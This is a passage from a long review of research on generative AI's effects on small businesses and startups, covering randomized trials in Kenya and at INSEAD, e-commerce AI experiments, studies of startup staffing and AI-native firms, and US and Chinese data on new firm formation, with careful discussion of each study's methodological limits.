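| 9 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $19,000 |
| 10 | $16,000 | $52,000 | $30,400 |
| **Average** | **$4,000** | **$7,600** | **$7,600** |
| **Median** | **$2,000** | **$2,000** | **$3,800** |

Average revenue rises 1.9-fold in both scenarios, but the median stays at $2,000 if one firm accounts for all the growth and rises by 90% if every firm with sales grows. An investor with equal stakes in all ten firms would gain the same amount either way. A founder usually owns only one firm, so the typical founder gains only in the second scenario.

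The INSEAD result looks closer to the breakout story, though less extreme. Kim and colleagues found the largest revenue gains at the 90th percentile and above, which in a group of 255 means roughly the top 25 firms. A single lucky startup is unlikely to explain the result, because it would have needed extra revenue of about 230 times the control group's average to raise the average of all 255 firms by 90%. A couple of dozen strong performers could together have produced that increase. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme, with four paying customers and no technical hires. It did so with an AI system that sorted tenders, checked them for compliance and priced the bids.

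A puzzling chart from the paper, discussed in *The Mapping Problem*, also supports this. It puts the share of firms with revenue at 48.1% in the control group and 46.6% in the group with the case studies. The notes do not give the chart's week, but it is probably a later one, since only about a third of the startups had revenue at the outset. If so, the course did not increase the number of startups earning money, and the firms that had revenue earned more. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers, unless some founders counted customers who had signed up but not yet paid.

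Nielsen reports that the gains were not strongly concentrated among startups that were already ahead when the programme began, or among founders with technical training. In Kenya, by contrast, whether owners gained or lost depended on their earlier performance. One possible reason for the difference is that INSEAD had selected its participants, so even its weaker startups had capable founders. Another is that the workshops gave founders some of the judgment that weaker owners in Kenya lacked.

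### How much weight the startup results can bear

The abstract gives neither a median nor a margin of error for the 1.9-fold difference, and with revenue this uneven the margin is probably wide. The trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists three primary outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and survival six months after the programme. The index records whether a startup has a launched product, customers, revenue and investment. The amount of revenue was one of several secondary outcomes. Because a trial with many outcomes is likely to produce a striking result on at least one of them, the 44% rise in AI uses is more reliable than the revenue figure.

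Founders reported the numbers themselves in weekly progress reports. Two reviewers independently checked every reported AI use and removed duplicates, with a third to settle disagreements. But they could not add uses that founders left out, and founders who spent an hour each week looking at AI uses would be better at noticing their own. Neither Buteau nor Nielsen mentions checking revenue against bank or payment records. Founders in both groups were competing for $100,000 in seed funding and had the same reason to exaggerate, so exaggeration alone would not produce a difference between the groups.

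Ten weeks is also a short time for a company. The course may have brought forward sales that the other startups will make a few months later, in which case the gap will close. Early sales also don't show whether the work was good. *The Mapping Problem* objects that Kim and colleagues counted tasks without measuring quality or errors. It gives the example of a startup that used the AI agent Manus to draft plans for clinical trials, apparently without an expert to check them. A mistake there could cost far more than ten weeks of revenue. The survival results will help, but they were due after the paper came out in March 2026.

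The 39.5% fall in capital, about $220,000, refers to the amount founders wanted, which the registration describes as "investment expectations". AI may have made their plans cheaper, or the workshops may have influenced them, since the Ranger case presented putting off investors as a success. Actual investment seems to have risen, at least at the top, because Kim and colleagues found that investment gains, like revenue gains, were largest at the 90th percentile and above.

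The measure of labour demand was also based on founders' plans, in this case the roles they expected to fill. The startups with more AI uses and more revenue still wanted to hire as many people as the others. This does not support the idea that founders who learn to use AI well stop wanting staff, although they may need fewer people per dollar of sales. Buteau's *The rise of the AI-native firm*, which summarises a later study by Kim and Koning, reports that existing AI-native firms have 25% fewer employees.

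### AI built into a shopping platform

Many small firms get AI without choosing it, because the platform they sell on adds it. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomized experiments on a large international shopping site between September 2023 and June 2024. The site connects hundreds of thousands of sellers, mostly small businesses, with buyers in more than 100 countries. In each experiment, the company added generative AI to one step of its business for some shoppers (in one case, for some products) and left the rest unchanged. Prices stayed the same.

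The largest effect came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, which raised sales by 16.3%. Without it, those shoppers had no live help. AI that interpreted search queries and AI that wrote product descriptions each raised sales by roughly 2% to 3%. The researchers could detect no effect in advertising. They had no detailed sales data for two of the experiments, so they measured other outcomes. Sellers won 15% more of their disputes over reversed card payments when AI helped prepare the defence, and translation of live chats raised customers' reported satisfaction by 5.2%.

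Sales rose mainly because more visitors bought something; the average order size hardly changed. Returns did not increase and ratings did not fall, which is some evidence that the AI was not leading people to buy things they regretted. Fang and colleagues estimated that the four successful applications together added about $5 in spending per shopper per year, before subtracting the cost of the goods or the AI.

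The estimated gains were often larger for small and new sellers than for established ones, but too imprecise to establish a difference. There was clearer evidence that people who were new to the site, or had bought little there, responded more to the AI than regular customers did. Plausibly, AI helps most when people are unsure what they are looking at, and shoppers are less sure about unknown sellers. The experiments were not designed to settle this, since most of them randomly assigned shoppers to groups and every seller served both groups.

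The chatbot result is partly relevant to founders with online shops, because many one-person shops also leave questions unanswered at night. But the 16.3% gain came from a system that a large company's engineers built and ran. The company's managers also chose the seven steps where they thought AI was most promising, so those steps are not a representative sample of a shop's work. Fang and colleagues note that the gains could shrink once every competitor has the same technology. Two of the five researchers consulted for the company during the project, and a third was its employee.

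### What the trials compared

| Trial | Who took part | What chance decided | AI used | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues, Kenya | 640 owners of small businesses | Who got an AI adviser and who got written guides | GPT-4, in 2023 | No detectable average effect on revenue and profit; weaker owners lost, stronger ones may have gained |
| Kim and colleagues, INSEAD | 515 startups, all with AI tools | Who studied how other firms had reorganized around AI | Various leading models, in 2025 | 1.9 times the revenue, with the largest gains at the top |
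| Fang and colleagues, online retail | Shoppers and products on one platform, up to tens of millions per experiment | Which shoppers or products got AI at a given step | The platform's own tools, in 2023–24 | Sales up by between 0 and 16.3% |

Averaging these effects makes no sense because the interventions differed. The Kenyan trial measured the effect of giving owners AI advice, while the INSEAD trial measured the value of better ideas about how to use AI, given access to it. Sellers on the shopping platform did not have to learn anything.

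Results were better where someone had narrowed the choice of how to use AI beforehand. The owners in Kenya had to pick from about two dozen suggestions on their own, and the trial detected no average gain. In the other two settings, the choice was narrowed through worked examples from other startups or by building the AI into a particular step. This pattern is consistent with the view that choosing where to apply AI is the hard part. But the INSEAD startups also had models two years newer, far more resources and probably more customers within reach, which could explain their better results. Only a trial that gave both kinds of help to similar firms could separate these explanations.

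The main results of all three trials leave out founders' working hours, so trials of this kind have largely not tested whether AI lets founders earn more per hour.

### Trials that have not reported yet

Several registered trials should add to this evidence. Most involve businesses more like those studied in Kenya than those at INSEAD. No revenue or profit results from these trials have appeared so far.

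The Indonesian trial has the most useful design because it would show whether AI adds anything that simpler software does not. In *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, Cirera and colleagues (2026) plan to divide 600 unregistered businesses into four groups of 150. One group gets an AI assistant, another gets ordinary business-management software, a third gets both, and the last gets neither. The team scheduled the first round of surveys for August and September 2026 and the last for 2027. The primary outcomes are use of the tools and whether firms register with the authorities, and the secondary outcomes are sales and profits. The groups are less than half the size of those in Kenya, where researchers could not estimate an average effect precisely, so this trial could easily miss a moderate change in profit.

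*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial with 332 entrepreneurs in and around Kampala. For a year, until mid-November 2026, half had access to a language model adapted to help them understand their market and attract customers. Its purpose is narrower than the Kenyan adviser's and closer to the problem that limits many small firms. Sales and profits are among the main outcomes. The registration also provides for using platform records, which could show whether heavy users fared differently.

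A pilot in Tanzania tests a voice assistant that answers callers' questions, so they don't need to read or type. The registration, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, describes the assistant as part of an automated telephone service run by the company Viamo. The pilot also tests recorded lessons on credit and on taking payments. The project focuses on women who run businesses, and IPA's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI* presents it as a test of whether such tools improve financial knowledge and help owners make better decisions. A pilot of this kind may show whether people use the service before it can show whether they earn more.

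The trial closest to INSEAD's question is *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025), a registered test in Chile of a short online course for about 900 owners of very small businesses. The course teaches marketing, stock control, record-keeping and financial planning through exercises in prompting an AI. Revenue and profit are among the trial's primary outcomes, and the researchers planned their last survey for about six months after the course began in October 2025. The control group gets no course until that survey is over, so if the trained owners earn more, it will be hard to tell whether the AI or the business lessons made the difference.

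## Startup records before and after ChatGPT

The trials in Kenya and at INSEAD measured founders' earnings over only two or three months. Gupta and colleagues tracked their 94,789 American startups from July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, to August 2025, almost three years after it. They found the startups in Crunchbase and PitchBook, two databases of young companies that might attract venture capital. The average startup had 11 employees and had raised $3.1 million, but at least half had raised nothing. Staff records came from Revelio Labs, which compiles public LinkedIn profiles.

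### How the comparison works

Each startup's AI exposure score depends on the jobs its staff held between September and November 2022. Gupta and colleagues took existing estimates of each occupation's exposure and averaged them across the startup's staff:

exposure of a startup = sum over its occupations of (share of staff in the occupation × exposure of the occupation)

A hypothetical ten-person startup has four programmers whose tasks are 50% exposed, three salespeople at 30% and three laboratory technicians at 10%. Its exposure score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.32, or 32%. The score stays fixed, so it doesn't fall if the startup later dismisses its programmers.

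If staff numbers grew by 10% at less exposed startups after ChatGPT's release and by 9% at more exposed ones, the method's estimate of AI's effect would be a reduction of one percentage point. A reported "reduction" in staff is therefore relative to other startups, and the firm may still have grown.

This reasoning assumes that, without ChatGPT, more and less exposed startups would have changed at the same rate, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but Gupta and colleagues made the assumption more plausible by comparing startups within the same industry and state and accounting for differences in age, size and earlier growth. They also checked the quarters before the release and found that the gap between more and less exposed startups was steady.

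### What "full exposure" means for a real startup

The main result is that a fully exposed startup had about 8% fewer employees after ChatGPT's release than it would otherwise have had. A startup is fully exposed if AI could do or speed up every task of every person on its staff. Hardly any startups are close to fully exposed, and only a tenth have an exposure score above 50%.

The estimate comes from a model that multiplies a startup's staff by e^(−0.0784 × E), where E is the startup's exposure. At E = 1, staff falls by 7.5%, which the paper's introduction rounds to 8%. Two startups whose exposure differs by ten percentage points, about one standard deviation, should differ in staff by only 0.8%, or about one job for every dozen startups of average size.

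Most of the paper's other results for existing startups are also for full exposure, so they need the same conversion. Like the paper's models, the last column of this table assumes that each effect grows steadily with exposure.

| Outcome after ChatGPT's release | At full exposure | For ten points more exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 7.5% fewer | 0.8% fewer |
| Rate at which staff leave | 25% higher | 2.5% higher |
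| GitHub contributions | 64% more | 5% more |
| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales | 25% higher | 2.5% higher |
| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales per employee | 20% higher | 2% higher |
| Chance of a venture capital round | 21% higher | 2% higher |
| Total funding raised | 50% more | 4% more |

Gupta and colleagues estimate a 3.1% fall in staff at the median startup, compared with a startup that has no exposed tasks. Such startups are rare, since nine in ten have exposure scores of at least 25%. An increase in exposure from 25% to 50%, a range that covers most of the sample, is associated with about 1.9% fewer staff. When the team split the startups at the median exposure, the more exposed half had 0.6% fewer staff than the other half, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

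The average exposure is 31% in the paper's text but 39% in its summary statistics. The 3.1% figure uses the median, which is 41%. The choice of index matters more than this discrepancy. An index based on how useful Microsoft's Copilot assistant would be for each occupation gave an implied fall of 5.5% for the median startup.

*Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where three of the four researchers work, reports that the "most exposed" startups cut employment by about 8%. This summary leaves out how the estimate scales with exposure. Under the model, employment at a startup with 50% exposure would fall by less than 4%, even compared with a startup with no exposure.

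### Who left, and which founders cut most

Exposed startups shrank because more people left, while their hiring rate hardly changed. The share of staff at manager level or above rose by 1.8 percentage points at full exposure, from a base of 59%. The average job also involved slightly less hands-on work, such as coding or analysis, according to a language model's ratings of job titles. The losses therefore fell mostly on junior staff and people who carry out work rather than direct it, though a ten-point difference in exposure raised the senior share by only about 0.2 points.

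Gupta and colleagues think most of these people did not choose to leave. In a little under half of the additional departures, the person's profile showed no new job for at least six months. Nearly all of the net increase in departures led to jobs with lower estimated pay. Both findings are rough, because people may be slow to update their profiles after starting a new job, and Revelio estimates pay from job titles, employers and locations. The number of leavers who founded companies did not clearly rise.

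The founder's technical background made a large difference. At full exposure, startups had 19% fewer staff if their founders had computer science degrees and about 5% fewer if they did not. The figures were 14% for founders with coding experience and about 3% for those without. Neither previous experience founding a company nor venture capital raised before ChatGPT came out made a detectable difference.

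Gupta and colleagues conclude that technical founders adopted AI faster and reorganized more of their work around it. This fits the INSEAD trial, *Mapping AI into Production*, in which finding uses for AI was a bottleneck even for founders who already had the tools. Another possible explanation is that when money is short, a founder who can program can dismiss an engineer and write the code personally, with or without AI.

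Staff numbers fell by about 14% at full exposure where AI could do the core tasks of people's jobs. Where the exposed tasks were secondary, such as writing documentation in a job that mainly involved other work, staff numbers appeared to rise by about 19%, though that estimate is imprecise. An exposure score that mixes the two kinds of task may hide both effects.

In a broader sample of 464,877 American firms, those aged one to five had about 12% fewer staff at full exposure, while those older than 25 years showed almost no change overall. Young firms change their staff more readily in response to any shock, so this difference alone doesn't show that they use AI better.

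### Whether output rose

Fewer staff would mean higher productivity only if output held up. Gupta and colleagues measured output by sales and by code contributions on GitHub, and both measures have serious weaknesses.

The 64% rise in GitHub contributions comes from the fifth of startups that the team could match to the site. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and its standard error implies a confidence interval from a 7% fall to a 190% rise. The 75% increase in contributions per active contributor at full exposure is somewhat firmer. Both results measure coding activity. Chen and Stratton's data on engineering teams showed that firms can produce much more code without finishing more projects, so extra contributions may not mean that a startup had more to sell.

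Sales should be a better measure than code counts, and the paper uses them to answer this objection. The detailed results are for startups in the top fifth for sales, although the introduction refers to the top quarter. A fully exposed startup was 25% more likely to be in the top fifth for total sales and 20% more likely to be in the top fifth for sales per employee. Both results are statistically significant.

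The sales figures come from Data Axle, a company that sells business records, and for private firms they are mostly estimates. According to Data Axle's *Location Sales Volume*, verifiable figures for private businesses are almost impossible to get, so the company multiplies the number of people at a location by the average sales per employee in the firm's industry and county. Some headquarters records do contain actual sales taken from annual reports or the press, according to the *Methodology statement* (2023) of Esri, a mapping company that licenses the data, but startups seldom publish annual reports.

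Data Axle's sales estimates cannot show the productivity gain that Gupta and colleagues were looking for, because its method multiplies a firm's headcount by an industry average. Suppose two software startups in the same county each have ten employees, and the industry average is $200,000 in sales per employee. Data Axle would estimate sales of $2 million for both. If one uses AI to double its real sales with the same ten people, its estimate stays at $2 million. If it then lays off two of them and keeps every customer, its estimate falls to $1.6 million.

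The figures for exposed startups may have gone up because average sales per employee rose faster in the detailed industries where these startups are common. Errors in staff counts could also explain the increase, since Data Axle estimates how many people work at each location as well. If a startup's LinkedIn headcount fell while Data Axle's count stayed out of date, dividing the sales estimate by the LinkedIn figure would show a rise in sales per employee that never happened. The minority of records with real sales figures might also account for some of the result. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that each productivity measure is noisy and covers only some of the firms, but they treat the estimates as the dollar value of sales. At least half of the sales figures in their data are zero.

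The funding results rest on better records, because Crunchbase and PitchBook list actual investment rounds. More exposed startups were more likely to raise venture capital after ChatGPT came out, but the estimate that they were 59% more likely to raise a late-stage round depends on adjusting for their earlier size and growth. Without those adjustments, it falls to 14% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors may have paid more for exposed startups because those startups worked more efficiently. But from 2023 investors were also eager to back companies connected with AI, and a startup full of programmers and writers could more easily present itself that way than one full of technicians.

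### Missing contractors and the end of cheap funding

LinkedIn profiles record a startup's employees reasonably well but its other workers poorly. A freelancer with six clients may list none of them. If a startup replaced a junior designer with a freelancer, its recorded staff would fall even though a person still did the work. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for how easily each startup's jobs could move abroad or be done remotely, and the estimated fall at full exposure was still about 6%. With a further adjustment for the share of technology jobs, it was about 5%. However, these adjustments do not cover a startup that hires a local freelancer for work an employee used to do.

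A more serious concern is that funding became scarce at about the same time. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and investors became more cautious. The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* reports that Frank and colleagues found prospects for graduates in AI-exposed jobs had worsened months before ChatGPT came out. It lists higher interest rates as one possible reason, along with a fall in job postings for software developers and a correction after the pandemic hiring surge.

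*Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, raises the same timing problem. According to the account of the paper in Engineering Prompts' *AI and jobs*, job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022 and had been falling for about six months when ChatGPT appeared.

Gupta and colleagues have a partial answer, since the AI-exposed startups in their data began to fall behind only after ChatGPT's release. A Stanford team studying young workers in exposed jobs also found that the timing depends on the method. When it compared people within the same firms, the fall in employment started later and had reached about 16% by October 2025 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

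But the startups began losing staff in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, from December 2022 to February 2023, when few companies could have reorganized around a chatbot that was a few weeks old. A funding squeeze could also explain the timing, because a startup that failed to raise money in mid-2022 might not have had to dismiss people until its cash ran low the following winter.

Two of the paper's results suggest that the funding squeeze does not fully explain the fall in staff. The fall was just as large when the team left out every startup that had venture capital before ChatGPT, though this check is not conclusive because some of the remaining startups were probably hoping for a first round. More exposed startups also went on to raise more money than the others, which would be unexpected if investors had abandoned them. The gap in staff kept widening after early 2023, whereas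 a one-off correction after the pandemic would probably have levelled off. It is reasonable to believe that AI caused part of the shortfall, but the losses of the first few months probably had other causes.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared job postings for occupations more and less exposed to AI and found little sign that AI had caused a distinct fall in demand for workers. That is compatible with the findings for startups, where hiring stayed flat and the change came from departures, which job postings don't record.

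### More startups, with fewer people in each

Gupta and colleagues also examined whether AI led to more startups. They divided the country into 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state, and compared the more exposed half with the less exposed half. The paper sometimes calls the more exposed half "fully exposed", but these estimates compare two halves of the real data, so they don't need to be scaled down.

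After ChatGPT came out, the more exposed markets gained about 6% more new startups than they otherwise would have. The average market had fewer than one new startup a quarter, so the increase amounts to about one extra startup per market every five or six years. The number of active startups rose by just under 1%. New startups were about 7% smaller than before, although that estimate is imprecise, and existing ones were about 5% smaller.

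Investors changed their behaviour in the same direction. Venture capital firms that had specialised in markets more exposed to AI made first investments that were about 12% smaller, and 7% to 8% more of them. The total amount they invested did not change detectably. Gupta and colleagues compare this with the arrival of Amazon's rented computing services, which let startups avoid buying their own servers and led investors to put small amounts into many companies. On this view, investors can afford to try more companies because AI lets each one start with fewer people.

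The new startups may also have been mostly selling AI products. ChatGPT created a market for tools built on language models, and people would have founded companies to serve it even if AI had saved them no work. When the team studied staff cuts at existing startups, it checked for this by removing every firm that described its product in terms of generative AI, and most of the effect remained. It did not report a similar check for new firms.

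The paper's data are too imprecise to show whether new startups replaced all of the lost jobs or none of them, which weakens its conclusion that total startup employment stayed the same. The estimate for the more exposed markets is a fall of 0.6%, with a confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 0.9% rise. That range is wide compared with the job losses at existing startups, which had only 0.6% fewer staff in the more exposed half of the sample.

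### Startups built around AI

The 94,789 startups that Gupta and colleagues tracked all existed before ChatGPT and had to adapt to it. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) examines how startups differ when their founders build them around AI. Its main sample was 2,891 companies that went through Y Combinator, a programme for new startups, between 2020 and 2024. About a third labelled themselves AI companies. The researchers repeated the analysis on a much larger set of venture-backed startups from PitchBook, using a statistical model to identify AI firms from their company descriptions.

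AI-native startups in the Y Combinator sample had 25% fewer employees than other startups in the same industry and intake. Engineers made up a 13% greater share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Their hierarchies were half a level flatter on a seven-level scale. Their staff were disproportionately male, based in Silicon Valley and educated at elite universities, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*.

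The raw gap in headcount was far larger. *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, an article in HCAMag, a trade magazine for personnel managers, reports an average of 13 workers at AI startups and 42 at the rest. Most of that difference disappears when firms are compared within the same industry and intake, probably because AI startups tend to be newer and have had less time to hire. In the PitchBook sample, the adjusted gap was only 12%. The statistical model must have put some firms in the wrong group, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

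Kim and Koning describe their findings as correlations. Founders who choose AI products may differ from other founders in ambition, skill or preference for small teams, and some companies may call themselves AI firms because investors like the label. The staff data are from January 2025, and Marginal Revolution's *AI-Native Firms* (2026), a post on an economics blog, notes that the results predate the newest tools. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the gap may be wider now.

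Both studies found fewer junior staff where AI mattered more. However, Gupta and colleagues found a higher share of managers at exposed startups, while Kim and Koning found a lower share at AI-native ones. A likely reason is that an existing firm that loses junior staff still has the managers who supervised them, whereas a new firm with few juniors never needs to hire as many managers.

### AI in the work and AI in the product

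Kim and Koning distinguish two ways AI could keep a startup small. In the "process channel", staff use AI to do their own jobs faster. In the "product channel", the company builds AI into what it sells, and customers use it to do work that the company's staff would otherwise have had to do.

Customers of the presentation company Gamma, one of the case studies in the INSEAD trial, type in a request and revise the result themselves, so each additional order takes some computing and almost no labour from the company. A design agency whose staff use AI might finish each presentation in half the time, but every new order would still take staff time. Antoine Buteau puts Gamma's staff at about 30 and its users in the millions.

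HCAMag reports that in Kim and Koning's data, companies with AI built into the product had about ten fewer employees than similar firms. The gap was widest in services such as tutoring and customer support, where AI-native firms had about 70% fewer staff than others in the same industry and intake. AI-native startups were also 2.6 times as likely to name tools such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot in their job advertisements, but startups that named these tools were no smaller than comparable ones that did not.

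This suggests that, for a founder who wants to stay small, the choice of product matters more than the choice of tools. Selling software that does the bookkeeping may free a founder from serving each client, which a bookkeeper with an excellent AI assistant still has to do. The evidence against the process channel is weak, though, because job advertisements are a crude measure of what people use at work. By early 2025, staff at many ordinary startups probably used ChatGPT or a coding assistant that their employers' advertisements didn't mention. If nearly all firms use the tools, comparing firms cannot reveal the tools' effect.

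Employee counts also miss some of the costs of selling AI products. A company that sells AI-written presentations may pay another company for every request to the underlying model, and those payments replace part of its wage bill. Counting only employees makes such a company look more productive than it is, just as DoorDash looks more productive when its drivers aren't counted.

### Why valuation per employee is not productivity

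Kim and Koning found that the AI-native startups had valuations comparable to those of other startups despite their smaller teams, and inferred that each employee created more value. For example, if two startups are each worth $30 million but one has 15 employees and the other has 20, the team of 15 is 25% smaller and its valuation per employee is one-third higher, at $2 million rather than $1.5 million.

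But a valuation is a price for future profits that may never come. Suppose both startups sell $1 million worth of software a year, or about $67,000 per employee at the first and $50,000 at the second. If investors become excited about AI and double the first startup's valuation, its valuation per employee doubles to $4 million, while its sales per employee stay at about $67,000. Antoine Buteau likewise says that valuation per employee reflects investors' beliefs and could fall if their enthusiasm cools.

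The PitchBook results suggest that investor enthusiasm matters a great deal. AI firms had a 76% higher valuation per employee but only 12% fewer employees. If valuations were equal, having 12% fewer employees would raise valuation per employee by about 14%. Most of the difference must therefore come from investors valuing AI firms more highly, by very roughly 50%. Investors may be right about those firms' prospects, but we would need revenue and cost data to tell whether the employees already produce more.

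## Counts of new firms and of firms without employees

Crunchbase and PitchBook leave out most new businesses, such as bookkeepers, online shops and freelance programmers, but government records cover them. Most headlines about a boom in one-person companies rely on figures from the US Census Bureau, although the bureau's monthly statistics don't list these companies separately.

### What the official American figures count

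The monthly figure in the headlines is the number of applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number that firms need before they can pay staff. People also apply for one to form a partnership or open a business bank account. Fortune (2026) reports more than 440,000 applications a month, over 90% above the pre-pandemic rate.

Few business applications lead to a firm with employees. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) uses Census Bureau data in which the average sector had about 24,000 applications a month between early 2020 and early 2025. Using a statistical model, the Bureau projected that about 2,100 of them, or 9%, would become employers within two years. The rest may become one-person businesses, sidelines or nothing.

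The Bureau separately counts applications that look likely to lead to hiring, for instance because the applicant plans to pay wages. Total applications began to climb again in late 2024, but the number in this group has stayed roughly flat, according to Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank's *The age of the solopreneur* (2026), a post from the payments company Stripe. In the information sector, which includes software publishing, applications rose by nearly 45% in a year, more than in any other sector, while the share of applicants planning to hire fell the most. These Bank of America Institute findings appear in 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal article.

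One would expect this if AI were replacing a software founder's first hires, but also if programmers who had lost their jobs were registering as freelancers. The 20% rise in one-person firms that the Nasdaq Economic Institute reports also comes from applications, according to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026), so it measures intentions to start a business. *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) reports that solo filings have doubled since 2019 while the number of full-time owners has stayed flat. Many of the new filers probably have another job.

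The best official figure for existing businesses is the number of "nonemployers", which have revenue but no paid employees. Fortune reports 29.8 million of them, based on data the Bureau published in May 2025. Their combined revenue was about $1.7 trillion, an average of about $57,000 each before costs. Some are partnerships with two or more owners, so the figure isn't a count of one-person companies.

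About four million solo operators had sales above $100,000 in 2023, twice as many as in the early 2010s, according to DoNews' *AI催生“独行创业者时代* (2026), an automated summary of the same Journal article. Prices rose by about a third over that period, which made $100,000 easier to reach.

The Bureau also changed how it classifies firms with high revenue. Until 2022 it assumed that any business above a certain revenue had staff, and it counted such firms as employers even if they reported no staff. Tedeschi and colleagues explain that it raised those thresholds after noticing solo operators with substantial revenue who did not seem to be hiring. The number of nonemployers with high revenue then jumped. The new figures are probably more accurate, but comparisons between years before and after the change mix real growth with the effect of the new thresholds.

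### New firms in industries that use AI more

Bena and colleagues compared industries to separate AI's effect on business formation from other influences. They scored each industry using December 2024 data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the chatbot Claude by work task. The method resembles the one Gupta and colleagues used for startups, but the scores are based on what early users actually asked AI to do. Software ranks near the top and mining near the bottom.

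The team then compared industries above and below the median score, before and after generative AI spread in late 2022. The table's ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Change in more exposed industries, relative to the others | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for a tax number | 4% more | 1% to 7% more |
| Applications projected to lead to an employer within two years | 6% more | 1% to 12% more |
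| New firms recorded by Data Axle | Over 20% more | 4% to 47% more |
| Employees per new startup in Crunchbase | 24% fewer | 13% to 35% fewer |
| Jobs in firms up to a year old | 7% more | 1% fewer to 17% more |
| Jobs in older firms | 3% more | 1% fewer to 8% more |

The paper's headline finding is that AI increased startup formation by 20%, but the official application data show a much smaller rise. This may be partly because those data divide the economy into fewer than twenty broad sectors, which makes it harder to separate work exposed to AI from work that isn't. The Data Axle records distinguish nearly 300 industries.

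However, those records contain only about 18,000 new firms a year, while the Census Bureau's projections imply that about 310,000 a year would have staff within twelve months. The typical industry had only seven new firms a year, and the estimated effect there is about two more. The method also gives an industry with seven new firms as much weight as one with 700, so the 20% is an average across industries. The total number of new American firms may have risen by much more or much less. More firms probably started in industries where AI is useful, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

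Bena and colleagues checked whether these industries were simply recovering from the pandemic. Leaving out 2020 made the estimates slightly larger. Letting industries that had lost more firms in 2020 and 2021 follow their own trend afterwards changed the estimates little. Scores based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot instead of Claude gave similar results.

The whole increase came from firms that started below their industry's usual size. The number that started above it did not change detectably. In California, Massachusetts and New York, which receive the most venture capital, the more exposed industries gained no more new firms than the others, so the growth came from the remaining states. Within an industry, the increase was concentrated in counties that had not specialised in it before. This geographic pattern fits the idea that AI can substitute for the specialists and investors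 a founder would otherwise need to live near, although remote work would have had a similar effect.

Among startups founded in 2023 or later whose websites gave enough information to classify them, 43% had a product that depended on generative AI. Only 1.3% of all the startups with such products built the underlying models or infrastructure, and most of the rest relied on another company's models. Some of the increase in new firms therefore probably reflects demand for AI products rather than work saved by AI. Bena and colleagues also found more startups that used AI internally, but those are harder to identify because firms publicize their products more than the software they use.

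Founders' backgrounds are evidence against the idea that people started these companies because they had lost their jobs. After 2022, founders in exposed fields were more likely than before to come from fast-growing employers, and no more likely to come from shrinking ones or to have taken a pay cut. They were less likely to have been managers, and more of them described themselves as having AI skills. But the data cover only founders of Crunchbase startups whose LinkedIn profiles the team could match, so they would miss, for example, a laid-off copywriter who registers as a freelancer.

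### Why one study finds more jobs and another finds no change

Bena and colleagues report net job growth at the industry level. Gupta and colleagues counted a different set of jobs, those at startups, and concluded that the total stayed about the same.

The 7% increase covers employers of every kind, but only in roughly their first two years. Most of the existing startups that Gupta and colleagues saw shrinking were founded between 2018 and 2020, so by 2023 they were too old to be counted in this group. Their job losses would be counted among older firms, where a few thousand positions at venture-style startups are too few to noticeably change the total. Gupta and colleagues added existing and new startups together within that much narrower population.

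The words "net" and "industry level" are also too broad, because they refer only to the total number of jobs in an industry's youngest firms, which employ a small part of its workforce. The estimate for older firms is too imprecise to show whether they gained or lost jobs, and the paper gives no combined figure for young and older firms.

Bena and colleagues attribute the job growth to an increase in new firms that more than offset their smaller size, but their own estimates imply a fall in employment. If there are 20% more firms and each has 24% fewer employees, total employment falls by 9% (1.20 × 0.76 = 0.91). The two figures come from different samples, so multiplying them may be misleading. Still, the claim of job growth depends entirely on the separate payroll data, where the increase misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Average pay in the young firms rose by about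 5%, which does suggest stronger demand for their workers.

With 6% more new startups, each 7% smaller, as in Gupta and colleagues' data, new startups would employ almost as many people as before. Both studies find that new firms start smaller, and both are consistent with new firms adding a modest number of jobs or none.

### New firms in China

The largest study of new firms, *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), used the registrations of 12.8 million companies in China between 2021 and 2024. It leaves out sole traders registered as "individual households", so the smallest one-person businesses are missing.

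The researchers divided the country into 166,156 hexagons of about five square kilometres. Someone had filed an AI patent in 6% of them between 2010 and 2019, and the researchers treated these as places with AI expertise, reasoning that people there would adopt generative AI sooner. They compared these hexagons with others in the same city during the same quarter, before and after ChatGPT's release.

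Hexagons with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Across more than 10,000 such hexagons and eight quarters, that adds up to about 410,000 firms, or 6% of all firms registered in China after the release. When Cai and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values across the whole sample, the estimate fell by half.

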